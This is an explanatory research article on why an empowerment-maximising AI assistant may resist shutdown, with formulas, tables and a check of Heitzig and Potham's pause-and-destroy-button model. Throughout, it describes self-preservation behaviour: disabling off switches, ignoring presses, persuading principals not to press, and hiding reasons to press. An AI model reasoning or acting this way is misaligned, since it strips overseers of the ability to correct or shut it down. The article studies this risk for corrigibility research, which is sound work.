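# Why an Empowerment-Maximizing Assistant May Resist Being Shut Down

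## What empowerment measures and why an assistant would maximize it

Empowerment, in artificial intelligence, measures in bits how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. It doesn't depend on what the agent wants. A person who can bring about many different outcomes has high empowerment, even if they care about none of them. Researchers first proposed empowerment as a drive for robots and simulated animals, something they could increase for themselves when nobody had given them a task. Later work applied the measure to assistants that try to raise the empowerment of the person they serve, called the principal, who may also switch the assistant off. Such an assistant doesn't have to guess what the principal wants, but it may have a reason to stay on, because some of what the principal can do depends on its help.

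### Actions, outcomes and bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the idea as an alternative to utility functions that engineers had to design and adjust for each system. They looked for what several advantages have in common. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in the bank all give their owner more options, and in the board game Othello it is better, other things being equal, to have more moves available. Simply counting an agent's available actions can mislead, because different actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to study communication.

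The theory describes a sender who chooses a signal and a receiver who gets a possibly garbled version of it. Mutual information is the amount that the receiver can learn, on average, about the signal sent. To apply this to a person acting on the world, treat the person's action A as the signal sent and the resulting state S as the signal received. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, write the quantity as a difference between two uncertainties:

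I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state before we learn what the person did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Mutual information is high when knowing the action removes much of the uncertainty about the result. It is zero when the result is the same whatever the person does, or is random regardless of the action.

Mutual information depends on how the person happens to choose. Someone who always presses the same button sends no information, however many buttons there are. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest value over all ways of choosing, that is, over every probability distribution p(a) on the actions. Empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to later states:

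Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

In the original definition, A is a sequence of n actions and S is the agent's own sensor reading n steps later, so an agent has empowerment only over what it can perceive. Work on assistants usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world. Both versions measure what someone could do, whether or not they do it, and the distribution over action sequences that achieves the maximum need not resemble how the agent behaves. Salge and colleagues begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

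When every action has exactly one result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Suppose a principal, working alone, can reliably bring about any one of 4 outcomes. The principal's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With a robot's help, the principal can bring about any one of 64 outcomes, which is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The robot has added 4 bits, and each bit doubles the number of outcomes.

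The word "reliably" matters because an outcome can be possible without being under the principal's control. Suppose the principal's third and fourth actions each led to a coin toss between the third and fourth outcomes. All four outcomes could still occur, but the principal could choose among only three kinds of result, so empowerment would drop from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits (own calculation).

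An agent's empowerment depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Salge and colleagues describe the first demonstration, a grid maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. In one step, an agent in the open can end on any of five squares, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a corner it can end on only three, because walking into a wall leaves it where it is, and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits (own calculation from the maze's rules). A helper that could move the walls could raise the agent's empowerment without knowing where the agent was going.

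### The trouble with inferring goals

The more usual plan is for an assistant to work out what the principal wants and help bring it about. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this plan in 2016 as the assistance game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in a shared environment to maximize one reward, a score for outcomes, which only the human knows. The robot must infer the reward from the human's behaviour while also acting to increase it. Faced with the 64 outcomes, this robot would form beliefs about which one the principal is after and help with that one, whereas an empowerment-maximizing robot would try to keep all 64 within reach without forming such beliefs. Ellis and colleagues regard empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment standing in for the unknown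 reward.

Inferring what a person wants can go wrong in several ways. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) points out that people act suboptimally with respect to their own stated goals, may not know their goals, and change their preferences. An assistant that mistakes a blunder for a choice will conclude that the person wanted the result. Even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm.

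*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises a harder problem. Assistance games require that a true utility function exists and that the robot can identify it, but several researchers have argued that human goals keep changing and that behaviour does not fully reveal them. More data would not fully reveal them either, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, so watching someone can reveal at most one bit about which goal they have. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits (own calculation).

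*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a small simulation. Heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on a grid. A robot could move the blocks but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. One version of the robot kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities as the person moved. The other took actions that raised the person's empowerment. Each condition ran for 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

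| Robot's method | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

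The percentages are success rates, and the step counts are averages over successful trials. The inferring robot failed because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal when it was mistaken or unsure about what the goal was. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so the two stayed stuck. The empowering robot avoided this because it didn't rely on a list of possible goals.

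When the assistant's list of possible goals was short and correct, however, goal inference succeeded as often as empowerment and got the person to the goal sooner. The case for empowerment therefore depends on how often that list will be long or wrong. This may be rare for a robot that fetches one of two tools, but it is hard to see how the list could be short for a general assistant that serves many people over months.

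### What an assistant needs to know instead

Heitzig and Potham call an approach "goal-agnostic" if it does not depend on what people want. Most of what a goal-agnostic assistant needs to know is how the world works. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to pass through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but opening A and D as well does not raise it further. The robot can work this out from the building's layout and the person's size, without knowing which room the person is heading for.

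The same holds for the principal with 64 outcomes. The robot has to predict that its help raises the number of outcomes from 4 to 64, but it doesn't have to know which one the principal will pick. Myers and colleagues say their method needs only one structural assumption, that the environment contains something that counts as the human's actions. Heitzig and Potham's assistant also needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and an understanding of what can lead to what, but it still forms no belief about which goal a person has.

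Designers also liked the kind of help that this objective favours. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Carrying makes the person passive, while clearing the path lets the person's own actions control where they end up, which is what empowerment measures. Ellis and colleagues similarly complained that coding assistants start out helpful and then write the wrong functions. They wanted an assistant that finishes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. They also had doubts about training on human feedback, since reward functions may represent human values poorly and optimizing them may produce manipulation or power seeking.

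The idea that an AI system should look after human options predates these experiments. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three empowerment rules, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training signal by adding the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the robot's ordinary reward, such as one for avoiding collisions.

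### Options that nobody wants

Having more options does not always give a person more of what they care about. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent that maximizes its own empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. For assistants, the question is whether higher empowerment at least makes it easier for principals to get what they want.

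Myers and colleagues prove that maximizing effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward if their rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, every state can eventually be reached, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Effective empowerment measures the influence people exert as they actually behave, rather than the most they could exert. The proof depends heavily on the first condition, which describes people poorly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust is.

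Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build a counterexample on that observation. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven toggle switches that have no bearing on them. With the toggle board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, and eight choices at each of three steps give 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals connected, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps or reach none, which gives 13 distinguishable courses of events, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment picks the toggle board, and the person can then attain none of the four goals.

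This counts against channel capacity as a measure of what people can achieve, though less clearly against every version of the idea. A measure of the influence people actually exercise would be zero for the toggle board, because someone pursuing their goals would exert no influence through it. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals and that it ignores the limits of human rationality. They instead use goal-attainment power, also measured in bits, which reflects how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably. For someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, it equals log₂ k. If each outcome in the earlier example is a possible goal, both measures give the principal 2 bits alone and 6 with the robot.

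### Corrigibility

An assistant that attends to what people can do might seem the natural candidate for one that people can correct. The usual word for the latter is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to an agent that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
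2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They do not expect an agent to meet these requirements by default. An agent that maximizes almost any utility function can reach higher values by continuing to operate, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. They want designers to build a system without that incentive, rather than leave it in place and block its effects one at a time, since a clever enough system might find a way around each block. Heitzig and Potham hope to get such a system from the objective itself, and argue that an assistant that maximizes human power will be corrigible as a consequence.

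An assistant that maximizes its principal's empowerment scores worse whenever the principal can do less. This objective seems designed to keep the principal in charge, but it also penalizes shutdown, because the assistant is one source of the principal's options. A principal who switches it off goes from 64 possible outcomes back to 4.

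## How shutdown becomes a loss for an empowering assistant

The assistant has a reason to interfere with its off switch when it adds up the principal's power over time and expects to be switched off, because shutdown lowers every later term in the sum. The fall from 64 outcomes to 4 doesn't give it that reason by itself, because empowerment measures what the principal could do, and switching the assistant off is one more option.

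### Having the switch

Suppose the principal gains a new action, switching the assistant off. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing among actions, so the new action cannot lower it, because the principal can still choose as before by giving that action probability zero. Empowerment rises if switching the assistant off brings about something the principal could not otherwise bring about.

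This rise, written b, is the value of having the switch, and its size depends on what pressing the switch adds. If "assistant off" is just a 65th outcome beside the other 64, b is log₂ 65 − log₂ 64, or about 0.022 bits. If the principal can bring about any of the 64 outcomes and separately decide whether the assistant stays on afterward, there are 128 distinguishable results and b is 1 bit (own calculation).

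The switch does not lower channel capacity, even though a press leads to a poor state, because channel capacity does not depend on whether the principal will actually press. This also holds over longer horizons, such as 100 steps, because the switch adds an action at each step and removes none of the old action sequences. An assistant that always picked the arrangement with the highest current channel capacity would leave its switch alone, and might even install one.

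Goal-attainment power, the alternative measure Heitzig and Potham use, allows for people who choose badly from long menus, so an extra option can lower it. For example, a person might be 20 times as likely to pick the option that serves their goal as any particular other option. Under the settings Heitzig and Potham favour, this person has the most power with a menu of 19 options (own calculation from their formula). If the switch were the 20th option, b would be slightly negative, and the assistant would have a reason to remove the switch even if nobody ever pressed it.

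### Using the switch

Real assistants act over time, and designers usually score them that way. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the sum of its future rewards. If the reward includes the principal's empowerment, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, the assistant works toward a total over many steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, but they note that a deployed objective would combine scores from all the states the robot's behaviour leads to, and that this can change which behaviour scores best.

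To compute such a total, the assistant has to predict which states will come next, including whether the principal will press the switch. The switch now affects the total in two ways. The option to press it adds b at the present step, but if the principal presses it, they will have 2 bits at every step afterwards instead of 6.

A discount factor, γ, sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the next step counts 99% as much as the present one, and the step after that about 98%. Power that stays at 6 bits then adds up to 6/(1 − 0.99), or 600, while power that stays at 2 bits adds up to 200.

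### Permanent shutdown

Let y be the principal's power with the assistant running, leaving aside the switch, and let x be the principal's power with it off. The loss from shutdown, d, is y − x, which is 4 bits in the running example. Let q be the chance per step, as the assistant predicts it, that the principal presses the switch. If the assistant disables the switch, it expects a total of

V(disabled) = y / (1 − γ)

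If it leaves the switch enabled, the principal has y + b now. By the next step the principal has either left the assistant running, with probability 1 − q, or shut it down for good:

V(enabled) = y + b + γ [(1 − q) V(enabled) + q x / (1 − γ)]

Collecting the V(enabled) terms on one side gives

V(enabled) = [y + b + γqx / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ + γq)

The assistant does better with the switch enabled if this exceeds y/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ + γq) turns the comparison into

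y + b + γqx / (1 − γ) > y + γqy / (1 − γ)

The first y on each side cancels, and since y − x = d, the condition is (own calculation)

**b > γqd / (1 − γ)**

The same result follows from asking whether to keep the switch for one more step. Keeping it gains b at once. It also carries a probability q of losing d bits at the next step and every step after that, and those losses add up to d(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which is γd/(1 − γ). If the loss lasted a single step, it would be only γd. The permanent loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

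This calculation treats a press as a chance event, like a power cut, and leaves out why the principal might press. An assistant that treated the press as evidence about what the principal wants could reach a different answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this possibility.

### A pause that the principal can undo

For a pause, suppose that the assistant expects to be paused at each later step with probability p, whatever happened at the step before. The principal keeps the value b in both conditions, since someone who can pause the assistant can also resume it. Expected power at each later step is y + b − pd, so

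V(enabled) = y + b + γ(y + b − pd) / (1 − γ) = (y + b − γpd) / (1 − γ)

Disabling the button still gives y/(1 − γ). Both totals now have the same denominator, which drops out of the comparison (own calculation):

**b > γpd**

The factor 1/(1 − γ) no longer appears because the value of having the button and the loss from using it both recur for as long as the assistant looks ahead. With a permanent switch, by contrast, one press ends the benefit and starts a loss that never stops. Heitzig and Potham's published button model leads to conditions of the same form.

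In this model, p is also the share of later steps the assistant spends paused, so p can be high even if the principal rarely pauses the assistant, provided the pauses are long.

### What the numbers look like

With d = 4 and γ = 0.99, a permanent shutdown at the next step means a loss of 396 bits in total (0.99 × 400). If the switch is worth 0.022 bits per step, the assistant leaves it enabled only if it expects the switch to be pressed less than about once in 17,700 steps. If the switch is worth 1 bit per step, the threshold is about once in 396 steps. The table gives the press probabilities below which the assistant leaves the switch enabled (own calculation).

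| Value of having the switch (b) | Discount factor (γ) | Permanent shutdown (q) | Pause (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 bits | 0.99 | 1 in 17,700 | 1 in 177 |
| 1 bit | 0.99 | 1 in 396 | about 1 in 4 |
| 0.022 bits | 0.999 | 1 in 178,600 | 1 in 179 |
| 1 bit | 0.999 | 1 in 3,996 | about 1 in 4 |

If each step lasts an hour and γ is 0.99, once in 17,700 steps is about once in two years, and once in 396 is about once in 16 days. A more farsighted assistant is much less tolerant of permanent shutdown but only slightly less tolerant of pauses. A pause button is therefore far easier to design than a shutdown switch, provided that the assistant believes the pause will end.

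The same inequality applies to corrections short of shutdown, such as retraining. Suppose the assistant expects retraining to leave the principal with 32 outcomes instead of 64, a permanent loss of 1 bit. If having the option to retrain is also worth 1 bit, the assistant would preserve that option only while it expected to be retrained less than about once in 99 steps (own calculation). If it expected retraining to make it more helpful, d would be negative and the assistant would gain by allowing retraining. So its tolerance for a correction depends on whether it thinks the correction is an improvement.

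### When the incentive disappears

The incentive to disable the switch vanishes in four cases, assuming that having the switch is worth something:

- The assistant cares only about the present step (γ = 0). This also removes its reason to do anything whose benefit comes later, such as clearing a path that the principal will need in ten minutes.
- Shutdown costs the principal nothing (d = 0). The assistant may be useless, or another assistant may be ready to take over with the same abilities. A prompt replacement can therefore remove the motive without making the assistant any less helpful.
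- The assistant is certain that the principal will never press (q = 0). A complaint or a failed task could change that prediction, so the incentive may return just when the principal has a reason to press.
- The switch does not appear in the assistant's model of the world. It then has no way to connect the switch with the principal's later power. This can hold for a small simulated robot, but a general assistant that reads manuals and news would probably learn that people can turn it off.

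None of these cases is a fully satisfactory basis for a general-purpose assistant. The second is the most practical, but it does not settle what happens when the principal wants to shut down all such assistants at once.

### When the incentive grows

Making the assistant more helpful strengthens its incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose an upgrade raises the principal's reachable outcomes from 64 to 1,024, or from 6 bits to 10, while the principal alone can still manage 4. The loss from shutdown doubles to 8 bits. If "assistant off" counts as one extra outcome, it also adds less value than before, because one more outcome matters less on top of 1,024 than on top of 64. The assistant now leaves the switch intact only if it expects a press less than about once in 562,000 steps, compared with once in 17,700 before the upgrade (own calculation).

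The loss also grows if the principal becomes less able to manage alone. If they forget how to do three of the four things they once did unaided, their empowerment without the assistant falls from 2 bits to 0, and d rises from 4 to 6 even though the assistant is no more helpful than before. Dependence of this kind is plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of conversations with AI assistants, found that these conversations have meaningful potential to disempower users, and it warned that optimizing for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's longer-term empowerment. The study is evidence of a risk, but it does not measure how much people can still do when an assistant is gone.

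An assistant could reduce the loss by teaching the principal to cope without it. While the switch works, the objective rewards this, because a higher x makes the loss from a press smaller. Once the assistant has disabled the switch, x no longer appears in its total, so the objective rewards teaching only if it also increases what the principal can do with the assistant running.

To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant assume that it will stop working at some rate whatever anyone does. This would keep x in the calculation. It would also weaken the incentive to resist, because pressing the switch would cut short a service the assistant expects to end anyway. With an assumed 1% chance of permanent breakdown at each step and a switch worth 1 bit, the assistant would tolerate a press about once in 197 steps, up from once in 396 (own calculation). It would still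 gain by preventing more frequent presses.

A plain sum counts each bit of power equally, however many the principal has. Heitzig and Potham's objective instead gives extra weight to times when people have little power, because they want the assistant to avoid such times. Losing 4 bits then lowers the objective by more than four times as much as gaining 1 bit raises it, so the assistant has less reason to keep an off switch.

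However, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI system's benefits rather than tell it to shut down. A more helpful assistant might therefore have a higher d but a lower q, and because the inequality depends on their product, the two changes would work against each other. If the upgrade that doubled d also made the principal half as likely to press, qd would not change. The assistant would then have less reason to resist than if only d had doubled, but this is not reassuring about human control, because the principal would have become less willing to use the switch.

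### What resistance could look like

So far the assistant's only way to resist has been to disable the switch, which gives up b and brings q to zero. Ignoring a press has much the same result, but doesn't require the assistant to interfere with anything beforehand. A switch that does nothing adds no outcome, so an assistant with an accurate model would give it no value.

The assistant scores highest if it persuades the principal never to press a working switch. Then q falls to zero but the principal still has the option of pressing it, so the total is (y + b)/(1 − γ). With a switch worth 1 bit, that is 700, compared with 600 for disabling the switch (own calculation).

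Some persuasion of this kind would be harmless, such as truthfully telling the principal that 60 of the 64 outcomes will be out of reach. But channel capacity doesn't distinguish honest advice from deception, because it depends only on what the principal could choose, not on how the principal came to choose it. Nothing in the sum rules out manipulation or deception, as Soares and colleagues' second requirement for corrigibility does.

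An assistant could also lower q by hiding reasons to press the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives the example of a language model that produces exactly the output its designers want because it reasons that they will shut it down if they catch it behaving badly. A principal who watched only for tampering with the switch would miss this.

### How this differs from ordinary self-preservation

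The idea that a machine might resist shutdown without a survival instinct is much older than empowering assistants. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It can play no more games once it is turned off, so allowing that is a very poor choice by its own standard. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that such a robot would have reason to store its data redundantly and copy itself, since both protect against the same loss.

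In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

Researchers call this kind of self-preservation instrumental, because survival is a means to some other end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contrasts it with self-preservation in a system that has come to treat survival as an end in itself. Like the coffee robot, the empowering assistant has an instrumental motive, but it is trying to protect the principal's options rather than a task.

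The assistant's motive for avoiding shutdown also differs from that of an agent that seeks power for itself. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, such an agent nearly always has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it has no power if it cannot act. Salge and colleagues similarly observe that for an agent that maximizes its own empowerment, having none is equivalent to death, so the objective supplies a "natural drive for death aversion". When an empowering assistant is shut down, by contrast, the principal's power falls to whatever the principal can do alone. An assistant that adds little to what a highly capable principal can already do may therefore have almost no reason to avoid shutdown.

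This makes the empowering assistant safer than the coffee robot in one respect. The coffee robot's objective puts no value on the person who might stop it. An empowering assistant that killed or imprisoned its principal would destroy the options it was trying to preserve, so its objective favours ways of resisting that leave the rest of the principal's life intact. But this protects only the people whose power the objective counts. If it counts only one principal, it doesn't protect a technician who comes to unplug the machine.

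The assistant's motive to avoid shutdown is more persistent than the coffee robot's, which ends once the coffee has arrived. Empowering a principal has no such end point, so the assistant has a reason to stay on for as long as its help makes a difference to the principal's options.

The assistant's behaviour can also be defended. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused, but they say it would do so only when this increased human power as they measure it, and they leave open whether that is undesirable. If the assistant gives someone 60 outcomes they could not otherwise reach, carelessly shutting it down could do them lasting harm.

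But d is the assistant's own estimate, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model of the world can skew an agent's calculation of empowerment. An assistant with a faulty model may count help that it isn't giving, and people are especially likely to want to switch off a faulty assistant. With the useless toggle board in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' counterexample, the principal would have every reason to press the switch, while the assistant would calculate a loss of up to 9 bits.

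## A published model with a pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham modeled a power-maximizing assistant with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most settings of the model, the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which they first posted on 31 July 2025, described this result informally and gave a worked example in a supplement. In August 2026, they restated the result as a proposition with a proof.

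The model's assistant maximizes goal-attainment power instead of channel capacity, and it doesn't simply add that power up over time. Both choices affect what happens to the pause and destroy buttons.

### From possible goals to an objective

The objective starts from a list of goals that the principal might have. A goal is a set of states that the principal might want to reach, such as every state in which the kitchen is clean. For each goal g on the list, the assistant predicts how well the principal would do if they were pursuing it:

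C(g) = expected value of γₕⁿ, where n is the number of steps the principal takes to reach g

A goal the principal never reaches scores zero. The discount factor γₕ represents the principal's patience and is separate from the assistant's discount factor, γ. With γₕ = 0.99, a goal the principal is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90, and one the principal has a 50% chance of reaching in ten steps scores 0.45. The prediction relies on a model of human behaviour that allows for mistakes, habits and wrong expectations about other people.

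Goal-attainment power combines the scores:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C(g)^ζ)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable control counts for more than luck. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. With that value, a principal who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A principal who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Power can be negative too. If chance alone picks one of 64 goals, the sum is 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, and the principal has −6 bits.

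Channel capacity penalizes randomness less than goal-attainment power does. In the earlier example, where the principal can choose either of two reliable outcomes or a coin toss between two others, channel capacity is 1.58 bits. Goal-attainment power is log₂(1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 1.32 bits, if we ignore delays and mistakes (own calculation).

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from requirements that they think a measure of power should meet. One is that the ranking of situations should stay the same if a delay shrinks every score by the same factor, which leads to the power C^ζ. Another is that if the principal's life splits into two areas that don't affect each other, the bits from the two should add up, which leads to the logarithm. The second requirement matters for the buttons because the model treats them as a separate area of the principal's life.

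The next step combines the power of several people:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the assistant penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2, while one person with 6 bits and another with none give P = −0.02, although the total is the same (own calculation). At this setting, no gain to one other person who already has a bit can offset the loss of someone's last bit. At ξ = 2, even gains to three such people cannot offset that loss.

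The assistant treats time in a similar way. It prefers steady power to an alternation of good and bad periods, and a parameter η sets how strongly. A further parameter, ρ, sets its dislike of uncertainty about which future will happen. The proof about the buttons sets ρ = 1 and assumes a single principal, and the objective then becomes much simpler. The assistant minimizes the expected value of

2^(−ξηI₀) + γ 2^(−ξηI₁) + γ² 2^(−ξηI₂) + …

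where I₀, I₁ and so on are the principal's power at successive steps. Each term is a penalty for having little power. If ξη = 1, every extra bit halves the penalty and every lost bit doubles it. A principal who has 4 bits at two successive steps incurs a total penalty of 1/8, leaving out the discount. One who has 2 bits and then 6 incurs 17/64, more than twice as much (own calculation).

Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to maximize softly, usually taking the best-scoring action but sometimes taking others. Their measure probably misses some important parts of power, and an assistant that maximized it fully might drive those parts to bad extremes. A parameter β controls how fully the assistant maximizes. The analysis of the buttons sets β to infinity, so the assistant always chooses the arrangement with the best score. A softer assistant would sometimes keep a button that it scored as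 harmful, or disable one that it scored as useful.

### Six states and two buttons

The model has two parts. In one, the principal pursues ordinary goals and has y bits of power while the assistant is active and x bits while it isn't. The other part contains the assistant and its buttons. The parts affect each other only through whether the assistant is active, so the bits from the buttons add to x or y.

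| Assistant | Working buttons | Principal's power |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | y |
| Active | Pause | y + 1 |
| Active | Pause and destroy | y + 2 |
| Paused | Pause | x + 1 |
| Paused | Pause and destroy | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | None | x |

A working pause button adds one bit because the principal can combine any ordinary goal with either pausing the assistant or leaving it active. With a destroy button as well, Heitzig and Potham count four combinations of paused or not and destroyed or not, which makes 2 bits. This overstates what the destroy button adds, since a destroyed assistant does nothing whether or not anyone also paused it. If we count the two destroyed combinations as one, the destroy button adds only 0.58 bits (own calculation), and the assistant has less reason to keep it.

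At each step, the assistant expects the principal to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q. The probability p is the same whether or not the assistant is already paused, so pauses are short when p is small. At p = 0.05, a pause lasts little more than one step on average.

An active assistant can change which buttons work, but only in a step when the principal hasn't pressed one. It cannot ignore a press or block one in progress, so its only way to resist is to disable a button beforehand. It also cannot persuade the principal to press less often, because p and q are fixed numbers.

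The proof compares three arrangements: no working buttons, the pause button alone, and both buttons. The assistant never considers keeping only the destroy button.

### When each button survives

When x and y are both large, the proof reduces to three approximate conditions. With d = y − x, as before, they are:

- The pause button alone beats no buttons if **γpd < 1**.
- Both buttons beat the pause button alone if **γq(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ**.
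- Both buttons beat no buttons if **γqd < (1 − γ)(2 − γpd)**.

The condition for the pause button is the earlier inequality for pauses with b = 1. The condition for adding a destroy button is slightly stricter than the earlier one for permanent shutdown, because destruction removes the pause button's bit as well as the d bits of help, although the assistant would have been paused for some of the lost time anyway.

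Suppose γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, so the assistant expects to be paused for one in 20 later steps. If its help is worth 10 bits, γpd is 0.495 and the pause button stays. The destroy button also stays, but only if q is below about 0.001, or once in 1,040 steps. If the help is worth 30 bits, γpd is 1.485 and the loss from the pause button exceeds the gain (own calculation).

In an odd exception, when d = 30 and q is below about 1 in 5,800, the assistant would keep both buttons even though it would not keep the pause button alone. A destroy button that the principal almost never presses adds one bit of empowerment with almost no expected loss, and in this model the assistant can get that bit only by keeping the pause button too.

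The proposition, which is stated in words, is that for most combinations of parameters the assistant disables the destroy button, but it keeps the pause button unless p, q or y − x is too large. The conditions show that q affects whether the assistant keeps the pause button only through the exception just described. If the principal is likely to destroy the assistant, the assistant disables the destroy button and then compares keeping the pause button with having no button.

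Heitzig and Potham also ran a numerical example with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. Unless q was negligible, the assistant kept only the pause button when p was below about 1/11. A principal who drops from 100 bits to 90 can attain only about a thousandth as many goals.

### A check on the proof

The penalty for each step is 2^(−ξη × bits) in the objective but bits^(−ξη) in the proof. With ξη = 1, the penalty for a principal with 6 bits is 1/64 in the objective and 1/6 in the proof. The proof's penalty barely changes when a principal loses a small part of a large total. A drop from 100 bits to 90 raises it by 11%, from 1/100 to 1/90, but multiplies the objective's penalty by 1,024 (own calculation).

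The mismatch probably dates from the 2025 worked example, in which Heitzig and Potham measured power by the number of attainable goals instead of its logarithm. With N goals, the right penalty was N^(−ξη), which equals 2^(−ξη × bits). The later proof measures power in bits but keeps the earlier form of the penalty.

Putting the objective's own penalty into the model changes the condition for the pause button. An assistant that keeps the button starts out active, and at each later step it is paused with probability p. Averaged over time with the discount, active steps get a weight of 1 − γp and paused steps a weight of γp. The button stays if the average penalty is lower than without it:

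(1 − γp) 2^(−ξη(y + 1)) + γp 2^(−ξη(x + 1)) < 2^(−ξηy)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(ξη(y + 1)) and collecting terms gives (own calculation)

**γp(2^(ξηd) − 1) < 2^(ξη) − 1**

The loss d now appears in an exponent. For the principal who has 6 bits with the assistant and 2 without it, and with ξη = 1, the penalty without a pause button is 1/64, or 0.0156, at every step. With the button, it is 1/128 while the assistant is active and 1/8 during a pause. At p = 0.05 these average 0.0137, so the assistant keeps the button. If the principal had only 1 bit without the assistant, the penalty during a pause would be 1/4, the average would be 0.0199, and the assistant would disable the button. A loss of 5 bits is therefore enough to make the assistant disable the button, while the published condition allows a loss of about 20.

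The table compares the two calculations for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05 (own calculation).

| Loss from shutdown (d) | Approximate conditions in the published proof | Penalty taken from the objective, with ξη = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | Pause stays; destroy stays if q is below 1 in 475 | Pause stays; destroy stays if q is below 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 bits | Pause stays; destroy stays if q is below 1 in 570 | Neither stays, unless q is below 1 in 8,400, when both do |
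| 10 bits | Pause stays; destroy stays if q is below 1 in 1,040 | Neither stays |
| 30 bits | Neither stays, unless q is below 1 in 5,800, when both do | Neither stays |

The numerical example changes even more. With y = 100 and x = 90, the proof's penalty with ξη = 1 gives a threshold of p = 0.092, which matches the published 1/11. The objective's own penalty gives a threshold of about 1 in 1,013 (own calculation), so an assistant this helpful would keep its pause button only if it expected the principal to use it very rarely.

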